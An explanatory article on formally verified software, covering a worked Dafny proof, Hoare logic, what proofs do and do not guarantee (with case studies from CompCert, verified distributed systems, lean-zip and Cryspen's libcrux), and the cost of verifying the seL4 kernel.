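# Formally verified software, its adoption, and its use on AI-written code

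## What is formally verified software?

Formally verified software has a machine-checked mathematical proof that it meets a specification. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must do. The proof covers every input to which the specification applies, including those nobody would think to test. In the essay *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the large systems that have been formally verified.

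The idea of proving software correct is about as old as the stored-program computer. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces it through a 1949 paper by Alan Turing on checking a large routine, a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd and a 1969 paper by Tony Hoare. For decades people mostly did the proofs with pen and paper, but today a program checks them.

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents a verified program as a triple (C, S, P), made up of code, a specification and a proof. Only the code runs. The proof is all the extra text that a checker needs to confirm that C satisfies S. The checker reads all three parts and either accepts or rejects the program. Zhao and colleagues point out that a correct program fails if its author left out a step of the proof, so rejection does not show that the code is wrong.

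### A worked example: the largest element of an array

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. It began at Microsoft Research, and Amazon's automated reasoning group now supports it. The Dafny method below returns the largest element of an array of integers.

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
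  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Without the lines that begin with `requires`, `ensures` and `invariant`, this is an ordinary loop. It starts with the first element as its candidate `m`, goes through the rest of the array, and updates `m` whenever an element is larger than `m`.

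The `requires` line is the precondition, which must hold before the method runs. In this case the array must have at least one element, since an empty array has no largest one. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which the method guarantees when it finishes. The first requires that `m` occur in the array, and the second that no element exceed `m`. A version in teaching material from the University of Utah has only the second condition, so a method that returned 100 for the array [5, 3, 7] would satisfy it. The first condition rules this out, because 100 is not in the array. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a sample file packaged with Dafny, has the same two postconditions for a method on sequences. It also includes a short lemma, which Dafny proves without help, that any two values satisfying both postconditions must be equal.

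The precondition and postcondition form a contract between the method and its callers. A caller must establish the precondition and may then rely only on the postcondition. The official guide to Dafny illustrates this with an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. After a call on the number 3, Dafny can prove that the result is at least zero but not that it is 3, even though the code returns 3, because a method that always returned 0 would meet the same contract. Ignoring the bodies of other methods lets Dafny verify a large program one method at a time.

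A verifier cannot check the loop in `Max` by following every pass, because the number of passes depends on the length of the array, which can be anything. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass through it. The invariant in `Max` has three lines: the counter `i` stays between 1 and the length of the array, `m` is one of the first `i` elements, and none of the first `i` elements exceeds `m`. Together, these mean that `m` is the largest element the loop has examined so far.

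Dafny now turns the method into logical formulas, which specialists call verification conditions. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, had already worked out such a condition for each kind of command in a flowchart. Write n for the length of the array and I(i, m) for the three invariant lines taken together. The loop then yields these conditions:

- Entry: if n > 0, then I(1, a[0]) holds.
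- Preservation: if I(i, m) holds and i < n, then after one pass the invariant holds again. That means I(i + 1, a[i]) when a[i] > m, and I(i + 1, m) when a[i] ≤ m.
- Exit: if I(i, m) holds and i ≥ n, then m occurs in the array and no element exceeds m.

All three are easy to check by hand. On entry, i is 1 and m is a[0]. Only a[0] has been examined so far, so m is one of the examined elements and the largest of them, and 1 ≤ n because the array is not empty.

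The proof that each pass preserves the invariant has two cases. If a[i] > m, the new candidate is a[i], which is one of the first i + 1 elements. Every earlier element was at most the old m, so it is smaller than a[i]. If a[i] ≤ m, the candidate stays m, which is still one of the examined elements, and a[i] does not exceed it. In both cases i + 1 ≤ n, because i was less than n when the pass began.

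On exit, i ≥ n because the loop has stopped and i ≤ n because of the invariant, so i = n. Substituting n for i in the invariant gives the postcondition.

The preservation argument works for any i and m, so one proof covers any number of passes through the loop, as in mathematical induction.

Running the method on [5, 3, 7] gives the following values:

| Moment | i | m | Elements examined |
|---|---|---|---|
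| Before the loop | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After the first pass | 2 | 5 | 5, 3 |
| After the second pass | 3 | 7 | 5, 3, 7 |

At i = 3 the test i < 3 fails, so the loop stops and the method returns 7. In every row m is the largest of the elements in the last column, as the invariant requires. The table checks only this one array, but the three conditions extend the result to every other non-empty array.

Finding the right invariant is usually the hard part, because it has to hold after every pass and still be strong enough to prove the result when the loop ends. If the programmer had written `1 <= i < a.Length`, the invariant would fail on the last pass, when i reaches n (and on entry too, if the array has a single element). If the programmer had left out the upper limit on i, Dafny could prove only that i ≥ n at exit, so i might be far past the end of the array. Dafny would also reject the invariant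 itself, because it would refer to elements that might not exist. Dafny must be able to prove that the index is valid for every array access, even one inside an annotation.

A University of Maryland course file shows the failures in order for a method that finds the minimum. Without the precondition, Dafny reports an error at the array access. Adding the precondition removes that error, but Dafny still cannot verify the postcondition because the loop has no invariant.

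Dafny automates the proof done by hand above. It translates the annotated code into an intermediate language, Boogie, and from there into formulas for Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. De Moura and Bjørner's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* explains that such a solver combines two things: the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and theories, such as arithmetic, that give meaning to symbols like + and <. For example, if an integer x must satisfy x > 3 and x < 5, the solver finds 4, but if the второй condition is x < 4, it reports that there is no solution. To prove a verification condition, the verifier has the solver search for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If no such values exist, the condition holds for every input.

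### Hoare triples and termination

The standard notation for this is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. It means that if the precondition P is true before the code C runs, then Q is true when C finishes. (In the earlier triple, P stood for the proof.) In the example, P is "the array is not empty", C is the body of `Max`, and Q is "m occurs in the array and no element exceeds m". Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation, with the braces around the code instead of the conditions.

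Hoare gave a small set of rules for deriving triples about large programs from triples about their parts. His rule for loops is the reasoning of the previous section in one line. Take an invariant J, a loop test B and a loop body S:

If {J and B} S {J}, then {J} while B do S {J and not B}.

The left-hand side is the preservation condition. The right-hand side is the condition at exit, when the invariant still holds and the loop test is false.

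Because the definition says "when C finishes", a Hoare triple in this original sense is a claim only about runs that end, which Hoare himself counted as a deficiency of his rules. His own example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The program starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and while y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proved, with no precondition, that at the end x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. But if y is 0, subtracting it leaves r unchanged, so the test 0 ≤ r never fails and the program runs forever. The theorem is still true, because it covers only runs that end.

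Computer scientists call this partial correctness, meaning that whenever the program stops, its result is right. Total correctness also requires that the program stop. Manna and Pnueli (1975) extended Hoare's method to cover it in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*. `Max` illustrates the difference if we delete everything inside the loop's braces. Nothing changes from pass to pass, so the invariant still holds, and the entry and exit conditions are as true as before. But the method never returns on any array with more than one element.

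Dafny would reject that version, because it also requires a proof that the loop terminates. The proof needs a quantity that gets smaller on every pass and cannot go below a fixed limit. For `Max` that quantity is n − i, the number of elements still to examine, and Dafny infers it without an annotation. In less obvious cases the programmer has to name the quantity in a `decreases` clause. Some loops are meant to run indefinitely, such as the main loop of a server. According to the *Specifications* chapter of the Dafny manual, a programmer can mark such a loop `decreases *`, and Dafny then skips the termination proof. The method containing the loop and any method that calls it must carry the same mark, which keeps the missing proof visible in the code.

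### How proof compares with testing and other checks

Most programmers gain confidence in their code by testing it. Of the methods for checking code, proof covers the most cases and takes the most work.

| Method | What it covers | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The inputs that someone tries | Inputs and the expected results |
| Type checking | Every run, but only for certain kinds of error | Type declarations |
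| Model checking | Every state that a model of the system can reach, often up to a limit on size or number of steps | A model or the program itself, the property to check, and often the limit |
| Automated verifier | Every input that the precondition allows, for any property that the specification can express | The specification, loop invariants, and hints when the solver gets stuck |
| Proof assistant | The same, including properties whose proofs are beyond a solver | The specification and a proof in explicit steps |

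The classic argument about the limits of testing comes from Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none.

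That is a slight exaggeration. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a function with a small finite set of inputs can be tested on every one of them, and passing all those tests is a proof. `Max` has too many possible inputs for this. There are 2⁹⁶ arrays of just three 32-bit integers, and Dafny's integers have no upper limit. Tests are still useful alongside a proof. Pearce and Groves, writing about a verifier for another language, call the two complementary because a test runs on the real machine and may expose a resource or hardware error that a proof about the program leaves out.

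Type checking is the form of proof that takes the least effort, and millions of programmers use it without thinking of it as proof. In `Max`, it guarantees that the method receives an array of integers and returns an integer, but a method that always returned 0 would also pass.

Model checking explores states exhaustively instead of sampling them. For example, a bounded model checker could confirm that `Max` is correct for every array of up to ten 32-bit integers without any loop invariant, or print a failing case if it found one. The result would not cover longer arrays. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Barrett and Tinelli describe SMT solvers, which Dafny also uses, as back-end engines for several kinds of model checking.

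Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and SPARK (for a subset of Ada) are automated verifiers. Leino writes in *Dafny*, the paper that introduced the language, that full proofs of what a program does traditionally required pen and paper or a proof assistant, while solvers handled only more limited checks. Better solvers and better-designed verifiers then began to handle full proofs as well.

The user still does a fair amount of writing. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury et al., 2026) notes that even a simple method may need more lines of annotation than of executable code. Solvers can also get stuck, because some formulas belong to classes that no procedure can always decide. A solver may then run forever or answer "unknown", and the user has to work out whether the code is wrong or the solver needs a hint. In an example from the Utah material, a method builds an array and calls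 `Max` on it, and the verifier has to prove that the result is at least as large as the array's last element. This follows from the postcondition of `Max`, which covers every element, but verification fails until the programmer adds an assertion that mentions the last element by its index. The assertion prompts the solver to apply the postcondition to that element.

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the user builds the proof in explicit steps. Each step is typically a command, called a tactic, that simplifies what remains to be proved, for example by unfolding a definition, splitting the proof into cases or applying a lemma. Some tactics prove routine arithmetic automatically, but the user directs the argument. Zhao and colleagues show the same small search routine in three languages. It finds the first position in a sorted list whose value is at least a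 given target. The Dafny version needs three invariants and one assertion. The Verus version needs six invariants, a termination clause and a block of proof that converts Rust's machine integers into mathematical ones. The Lean version replaces the loop with a recursive function that must return its answer with a proof that the answer is correct, which the user assembles case by case.

The extra labour of using a proof assistant reduces the amount of code that users must trust. Trusting a Dafny proof requires trusting Z3, which is a very large program. A proof assistant passes every finished proof to its kernel, a small piece of code that checks each step against the rules of the logic. The tactics that produced the proof can be complicated or unreliable, because a correct kernel will reject any bad step.

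The same holds when an AI system writes the proof. AI-written code has renewed interest in formal verification because language models write plausible code that can be subtly wrong. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He also thinks proofs suit these models unusually well, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

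## What does a proof guarantee, and what can still go wrong?

A proof about a program guarantees that the code meets its specification on every input the precondition allows, provided the trusted base behaves as the proof assumes. The trusted base is everything the proof relies on but does not prove. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) includes the verifier, the compiler, the build system, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware. It also includes the specification, but errors there have a different cause and are easier to discuss separately.

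Write T for the assumptions about the trusted base, Pre for the precondition, Post for the postcondition and C(x) for the output of the program C on input x. The guarantee is then:

If T holds, then for every x that satisfies Pre, the output C(x) satisfies Post.

Now suppose that a system containing C does something its users did not want. The possible causes follow from the statement:

- **The specification.** If T held and the input satisfied Pre, then the output satisfied Post, so the specification permits the result that the users dislike. The Utah version of `Max`, which accepts 100 as the largest element of [5, 3, 7], is an example.
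- **The trusted base.** If T was false, the proof promises nothing. A compiler bug that turned `>` into `<` would make `Max` return the smallest element, although the Dafny source and its proof were both fine.
- **Unverified code around the verified part.** Dafny can compile `Max` to C#, and a C# program can then call it with an empty array. Dafny checks the precondition only at calls written in Dafny. The fault may also lie in a part of the system that never touches `Max`.

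The last two overlap. Verified code usually sends network messages through a thin layer of code that its developers wrote but did not verify. The proof assumes this layer is correct, so the layer is also part of the trusted base.

### Bugs around the proved code

Compilers are in the trusted base of nearly all verified software. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) points out that an incorrect C compiler could undermine even the proof of the seL4 operating system kernel. One remedy is to verify the compiler as well. Leroy and others developed a C compiler, CompCert, and proved it correct in the proof assistant Coq. Its main theorem states that if CompCert compiles a C program without reporting an error, and the program has no undefined behaviour, then the observable behaviour of the resulting assembly program is one that the definition of C allows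 for the original. Observable behaviour means input, output and whether the program terminates. Undefined behaviour is an operation to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as overflowing a signed integer.

This is a strong theorem, but it is conditional, like the others. It does not guarantee that CompCert will accept every valid program, and a compiler that rejected them all would satisfy it. It also depends on formal definitions of C and assembly language, which Yang and colleagues call complex and error-prone. In 2011 it did not cover the compiler's front end, which reads the source text.

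Yang and colleagues tested CompCert along with mainstream compilers such as GCC and LLVM. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. A test harness compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares checksums of the program's variables. If one compiler's checksum differs from the majority, that compiler probably has a bug. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith's programs must avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard and must not depend on any of the 52 choices that the standard leaves to the compiler.

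"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on valid programs and silently produced wrong code. One version of GCC, which shipped with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a comparison of 1 and 255 incorrectly, so that 1 came out larger.

CompCert had silent wrong-code bugs too, but in parts that nobody had proved correct. Csmith found no bugs in the middle of the compiler, where the optimisations happen, although it found bugs there in every other compiler it tested. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the Csmith paper's summary that by early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

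This is good evidence for the proof, but Csmith's programs at the time contained no floating-point numbers, recursion, strings or dynamic memory allocation, so the six years of testing did not cover those features. Passing Csmith has also become less rare. In 2019 John Regehr, one of its developers, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or a miscompilation. LLVM got there after years of bug reports, whereas CompCert's optimiser had no wrong-code bugs for Csmith to find.

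Fonseca and colleagues asked a similar question about distributed systems, in which several servers hold copies of the same data and must stay consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. They examined three research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines whose code has machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, written in Dafny and C#, and Verdi and Chapar, written in Coq and OCaml. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, injecting random network and file-system faults, writing test cases, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

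| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not promise that a request takes effect exactly once, even if the network duplicates it |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two bugs could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs |
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
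| The distributed protocols | 0 | |

Chapar had a bug despite a correct proof, because its algorithm assumed a reliable network but its shim layer used UDP, a network protocol that can duplicate or lose messages. Chapar is meant to provide causal consistency, which means that a client that sees an effect must also be able to see its cause. In a run that triggers the bug, client A writes "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers A's first message again, and the server applies it, overwriting "Request" with "NA". Client C then reads "Reply" but finds "NA" where the request should be.

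Verdi's shim layer let a client inject commands. A key could contain a line break followed by the text of another command, and the server treated that text as a second request. Ordinary clients then received the values of the wrong keys.

The most encouraging result in the study is the zero in the last row, because the team searched for more than eight months, looked for protocol bugs in particular, and found none. Mature unverified systems have many known protocol bugs. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, objected that this is the wrong comparison. He wanted to know which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources, which can't be determined from the study. The study also excluded bugs in the operating system, the core verifier and the hardware, so it provides little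 evidence of how often those fail. The bugs it did find were in the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which typically came to a few hundred lines. A testing toolkit that the team aimed at these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

The proofs for all three systems cover the code that runs. Many projects verify only a design, which guarantees much less. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification that many programmers have implemented by hand. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in these implementations. Antithesis sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it is right that a proof about a design cannot show that a programmer followed it.

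### A bug in the runtime under the proof

The shim layers in the Fonseca study were part of the projects that used them. But a verified program also relies on software that its developers may never look at, such as the runtime, which allocates memory and reads files for the program.

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) quotes one of the library's main theorems. For any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte), compressing it at any level and then decompressing it returns the original.

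Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then gave the rest to a Claude agent with standard bug-finding tools. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib, the standard C library for the same job. The agent found no memory errors in the application code in 105,823,818 executions, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

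The first was in the Lean runtime, in a C++ function that allocates arrays. To store n bytes, the function requests 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It calculates the sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but the function gets 23. The runtime then allocates 23 bytes and allows the program to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header triggered the overflow. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan wrote. No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed it, because the theorems assume that an array of n bytes has room for n bytes.

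The second bug was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. No theorems had been proved about the parser, and it used the size in the header without checking it. If the header of a tiny file gave a size of several exabytes, the program tried to allocate that much memory and crashed, so an attacker could use such a file to shut down a service. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the size in the header with the size of the file.

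The proofs deserve less credit here than they might seem to. The tools that Gopinathan lists detect crashes, memory errors and undefined behaviour, but not wrong output, which is the subject of the theorem. The agent's own assessment attributed the absence of memory errors to Lean's type system, which also protects unverified Lean programs. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would send some other file. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem too. Lean-zip's other proofs, which cover the individual stages of compression and decompression, matter more for deciding whether the library does what its users need.

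### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

People looking for bugs in CompCert, the distributed systems and lean-zip could tell which parts the proofs covered. But in February 2026, two companies argued publicly about where a proof's coverage ended.

Cryspen was a Paris company that developed libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust. Its best-known parts implement ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures. Both are standards designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, described how Cryspen proved that its ML-KEM code never crashes with a "panic" and computes the right results. (In June 2026 Cryspen moved its cryptographic work to a spin-off called CE Labs, so some later documents use that name for the developers of libcrux.)

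The critic was Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, which sells security audits. The company's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (5 February 2026) began with a bug that Filippo Valsorda had reported the previous November. On some ARM machines the library produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value. The cause was an unverified substitute for a processor instruction that those machines lacked. Cryspen fixed the bug, but an outside developer had to file the security advisory.

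Kobeissi reported four new bugs in Cryspen's libraries and later a fifth. One library numbered its encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter and checked for overflow by comparing the counter with 2⁹⁶ − 1, a value that 32 bits cannot reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would return to zero and reuse old numbers, which can expose the messages. The same library left out a check that the relevant standard explicitly requires. Formal verification could have caught this omission, although Kobeissi wrote that it is not designed to catch such bugs. A proof against a formal version of the standard would have failed on the missing check, but nobody had attempted one for that code.

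Cryspen replied a week later. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) acknowledged the ARM bug as his own mistake and said that libcrux was an early release and not fully verified. He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users must also trust the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. He reported that the developers of HACL*, an older library now in Firefox and Linux, generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified source. The output also contains about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, and most of the bugs users had found in nine years were in that code. The developers had also twice found an error in a specification. Of libcrux, he wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

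In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported three bugs, all in the ML-KEM proofs. The first can be checked by hand. ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3328 to d bits and later expands them. To expand y, the standard multiplies it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then discarding the remainder, so the correct formula is (3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ. Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead, which is the right constant for shrinking, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 1664 / 2 = 832 instead of the correct answer, 0.

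The second bug was in the specification of encryption, which omitted a step and so added polynomials in two incompatible representations. In the first two cases, the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong. The third bug was a false lemma that a certain function returns only numbers that fit in one bit. The function extracts 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095.

A checker should have rejected both the lemma and any proof that correct code was equal to a wrong specification. According to Symbolic Software, the checker never checked them. The build files put the relevant modules on a list that the checker "admits", meaning that it accepts their claims without proof. Some modules were on the list because checking them was slow. Kobeissi found no automated run in the repository that turned on the slow proofs, while Cryspen's status page listed the modules as fully verified.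 Bhargavan had stated that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen merged any change.

Whether his claim about verified code still holds depends on what "verified code" means. If it means executable code, the claim holds, because none of the three findings makes the running program compute a wrong answer. But if the checker skipped a module, that module has no proof and is unverified, even if the status page lists it as verified. This is more damaging than the wrong constant, because users chose the library for its proofs. That April, Csmith developer Regehr (2026) described the core problem with formal verification more generally as "figuring out what was proved" and whether it matters to the user.

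Kobeissi also said that Cryspen blocked his account, closed his proposed fixes and then adopted them under its chief executive's name. A critic quoted in *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* thought Cryspen's conduct unobjectionable and Kobeissi's attacks disproportionate. Cryspen did change its practice, and the security policy in its *libcrux 0.0.4* promises advisories for releases with bug fixes from February 2026 on. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

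*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint last revised in June, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic software. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four were in specifications and proofs. The preprint also finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two companies differed in how well they documented what their proofs cover and in whether they ran the proofs automatically after each change. Existing verification technology is enough for a project to do both.

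Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that Apple proved its own ML-KEM and ML-DSA code against the same two standards. In an early version of ML-DSA, this work uncovered a missing step that in rare cases produced incorrect output. Apple fixed the error before release, and conventional testing would probably have missed it. Apple still recommends combining proof with conventional testing.

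### Timing, hardware faults and availability

An ordinary correctness proof relates a program's output to its input. Some important properties don't concern that relationship, so the proof doesn't cover them, even when the specification is right and the trusted base works correctly.

Timing is the standard example of something a specification can leave out. Suppose a function compares a guess with a secret four-digit code, one digit at a time, and returns "false" at the first mismatch. It satisfies the specification that the result is "true" exactly when the guess and the code are equal. But it runs slightly longer when the first digit is right. An attacker who can measure the difference can work out the code digit by digit, with at most ten guesses for each, or 40 in all, instead of up to 10,000.

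No postcondition on the result can rule out a timing leak, because a program that leaks secrets this way can still return the correct result. The usual remedy is to prove separately that two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets take the same branches and access the same memory addresses. Tools can enforce this by forbidding the program to branch on a secret, use one as an array index or pass one to an instruction whose duration depends on its operands, such as division on many processors. While verifying libcrux, Cryspen found that several other implementations of Kyber, the forerunner of ML-KEM, divided secret numbers and so leaked information about them. SandboxAQ's *Formally-Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography* notes that most tools handle either correctness or timing, so a project often needs two.

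Even a timing proof has a trusted base. A compiler may turn source code that never branches on a secret into machine code that does, and Bhargavan says Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program resists such leaks. Tools that work on assembly code, such as Jasmin and Vale, avoid this problem and can rule out certain classes of leak, but leaks from effects inside the processor may remain.

A proof that code correctly implements a cryptographic algorithm also doesn't show that the algorithm is secure. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their unreleased models had helped researchers find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A verified implementation of an affected algorithm would have the same weaknesses. Cryptographers can prove security separately, but those proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are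 hard, and a discovery like this can show that such an assumption is wrong.

Hardware faults violate the assumption that the machine follows its instructions. If a stray particle flips a bit in memory while `Max` is running, the result may be wrong even though the theorem is still true. A specification can cover faults that its author describes in advance. For example, Raft has to keep its copies of the data consistent when servers crash or the network loses messages, and a proof can include those events. Such a proof covers a server that stops, but not one that keeps running with corrupted memory and sends false data. Covering that case would need a different fault model and usually a protocol that uses more resources.

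Proofs most often fail to cover availability, meaning that the system keeps responding. Even a program proved totally correct could take a thousand years to finish. Proofs also commonly assume unlimited memory, although real machines run out. In one of Cryspen's bugs, the verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but the unverified code around it crashed on receiving the error, so anyone who could send a message could stop the program.

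Proofs can cover some aspects of availability. Cryspen's tools can prove that Rust code never panics. IronFleet's developers set out to prove that their system never gives a wrong answer and that it eventually makes progress, while Verdi's developers aimed to prove only that theirs never gives a wrong answer. Limits on time and memory are harder to prove because the specification needs a model of how much of each an operation uses on the real machine. Fonseca and colleagues recommend proofs of progress and resource use for the shim layer, along with tests that deliberately exhaust the machine's resources.

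## Why have most software teams not used verified software?

Few industrial software teams verify their code. Kleppmann wrote at the end of 2025 that even engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft rarely do, which he attributed to the difficulty and labour of writing proofs. The best record of that labour comes from the seL4 operating system kernel, because the people who verified it published detailed counts of their effort.

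### What it cost to verify seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that it does only the most basic jobs of an operating system, such as controlling access to memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers and everything else run outside it with fewer privileges. The kernel itself has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the proof. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each system call does. They generated a second, more detailed specification from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, then wrote the kernel by hand in 8,700 lines of C. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, they proved that the detailed specification does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed one allows. They also proved that the kernel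 never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a null pointer, whatever a program sends it.

The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the start-up code were correct. The verified part is 7,500 lines of C, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The team later extended the result to the compiled program and proved that, when suitably configured, the kernel stops one program from reading or altering another's data.

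The 2009 proof was about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of C.

Much of this work went into invariants, statements that must be true before and after every system call. The team proved more than 150 of them, and proving them took up 80% of the effort in the first of the two proof stages. For example, in some lists every item points to both the next item and the previous one, and an invariant requires the two sets of pointers to agree. Every function in the kernel that writes to memory through a pointer must preserve this invariant, even if it doesn't edit such a list. As a rough model, a kernel with F functions and V invariants has F × V facts to prove. Most are trivial, but each new function adds V facts and each new invariant adds F.

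Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) gives a total cost of $362 per line of C, including writing the kernel. The last column below divides that cost in proportion to the labour.

| Work | Person-years | Cost per line of C |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 | $35 |
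| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 | $144 |
| Specifications | 0.5 | $8 |
| Proofs about seL4 itself | 11 | $175 |
| Total | 22.7 | $362 |

The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years and the kernel itself to take 2, for a total of $127 per line. (Trustworthy Systems gives slightly higher totals, 25 person-years for the original and under 10 for a repeat.) They noted that 8 person-years is only twice what a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary kernel of this size. But their own kernel took about 2 person-years to write, so even in the forecast the proof takes three times as much work as the code.

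They also compared the cost with that of security certification. By an industry rule of thumb, certification to the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme, costs $1,000 per line of code, and that level gives less assurance than the proof. (The 2009 paper said $10,000, which the team later called a typo.) This makes proof a bargain for a company that would otherwise pay for certification. Most software teams never pay for certification, so they would compare the cost of proof with that of ordinary testing.

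Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the second proof stage began in earnest, and that stage uncovered another 144. Many were simple typos, but some could crash the kernel or open a security hole. The stage took about 3 person-years, or four to five working days per defect, not counting work on the tools. Few teams would spend that long on a typical bug, though it may well be worthwhile for a kernel that protects everything else on the machine.

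### Keeping the proof up to date

Software changes, and each change can break a proof. The seL4 team recorded what several changes cost.

| Change to the kernel | Size or effort of the change | Effort to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than a week |
| Faster route for common messages | A substantial optimisation | 5 person-months |
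| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last row is the most discouraging, because a change to less than 5% of the code took 17% of the original proof effort. A capability is a token that gives a program the right to use something in the kernel. The team added a kind that the kernel creates when a message arrives and deletes after a single reply. Before this change, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under tight constraints, and many invariants depended on those constraints. The team had to prove them again along many new paths through the code, and some turned out to be false there.

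So the work of maintaining a proof depends on how many invariants a change disturbs, and the number of changed lines is a poor guide to it. A manager deciding whether to promise a feature by June can't easily predict how many invariants it will disturb. The seL4 developers tried out changes in an unverified branch and moved them into the main kernel only after discussing them with the verification team.

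Verification also spared the team from fixing implementation bugs in the verified code, which is a large part of ordinary maintenance. In one case, a programmer who knew the proved invariants could cut a patch from about 20 lines to one.

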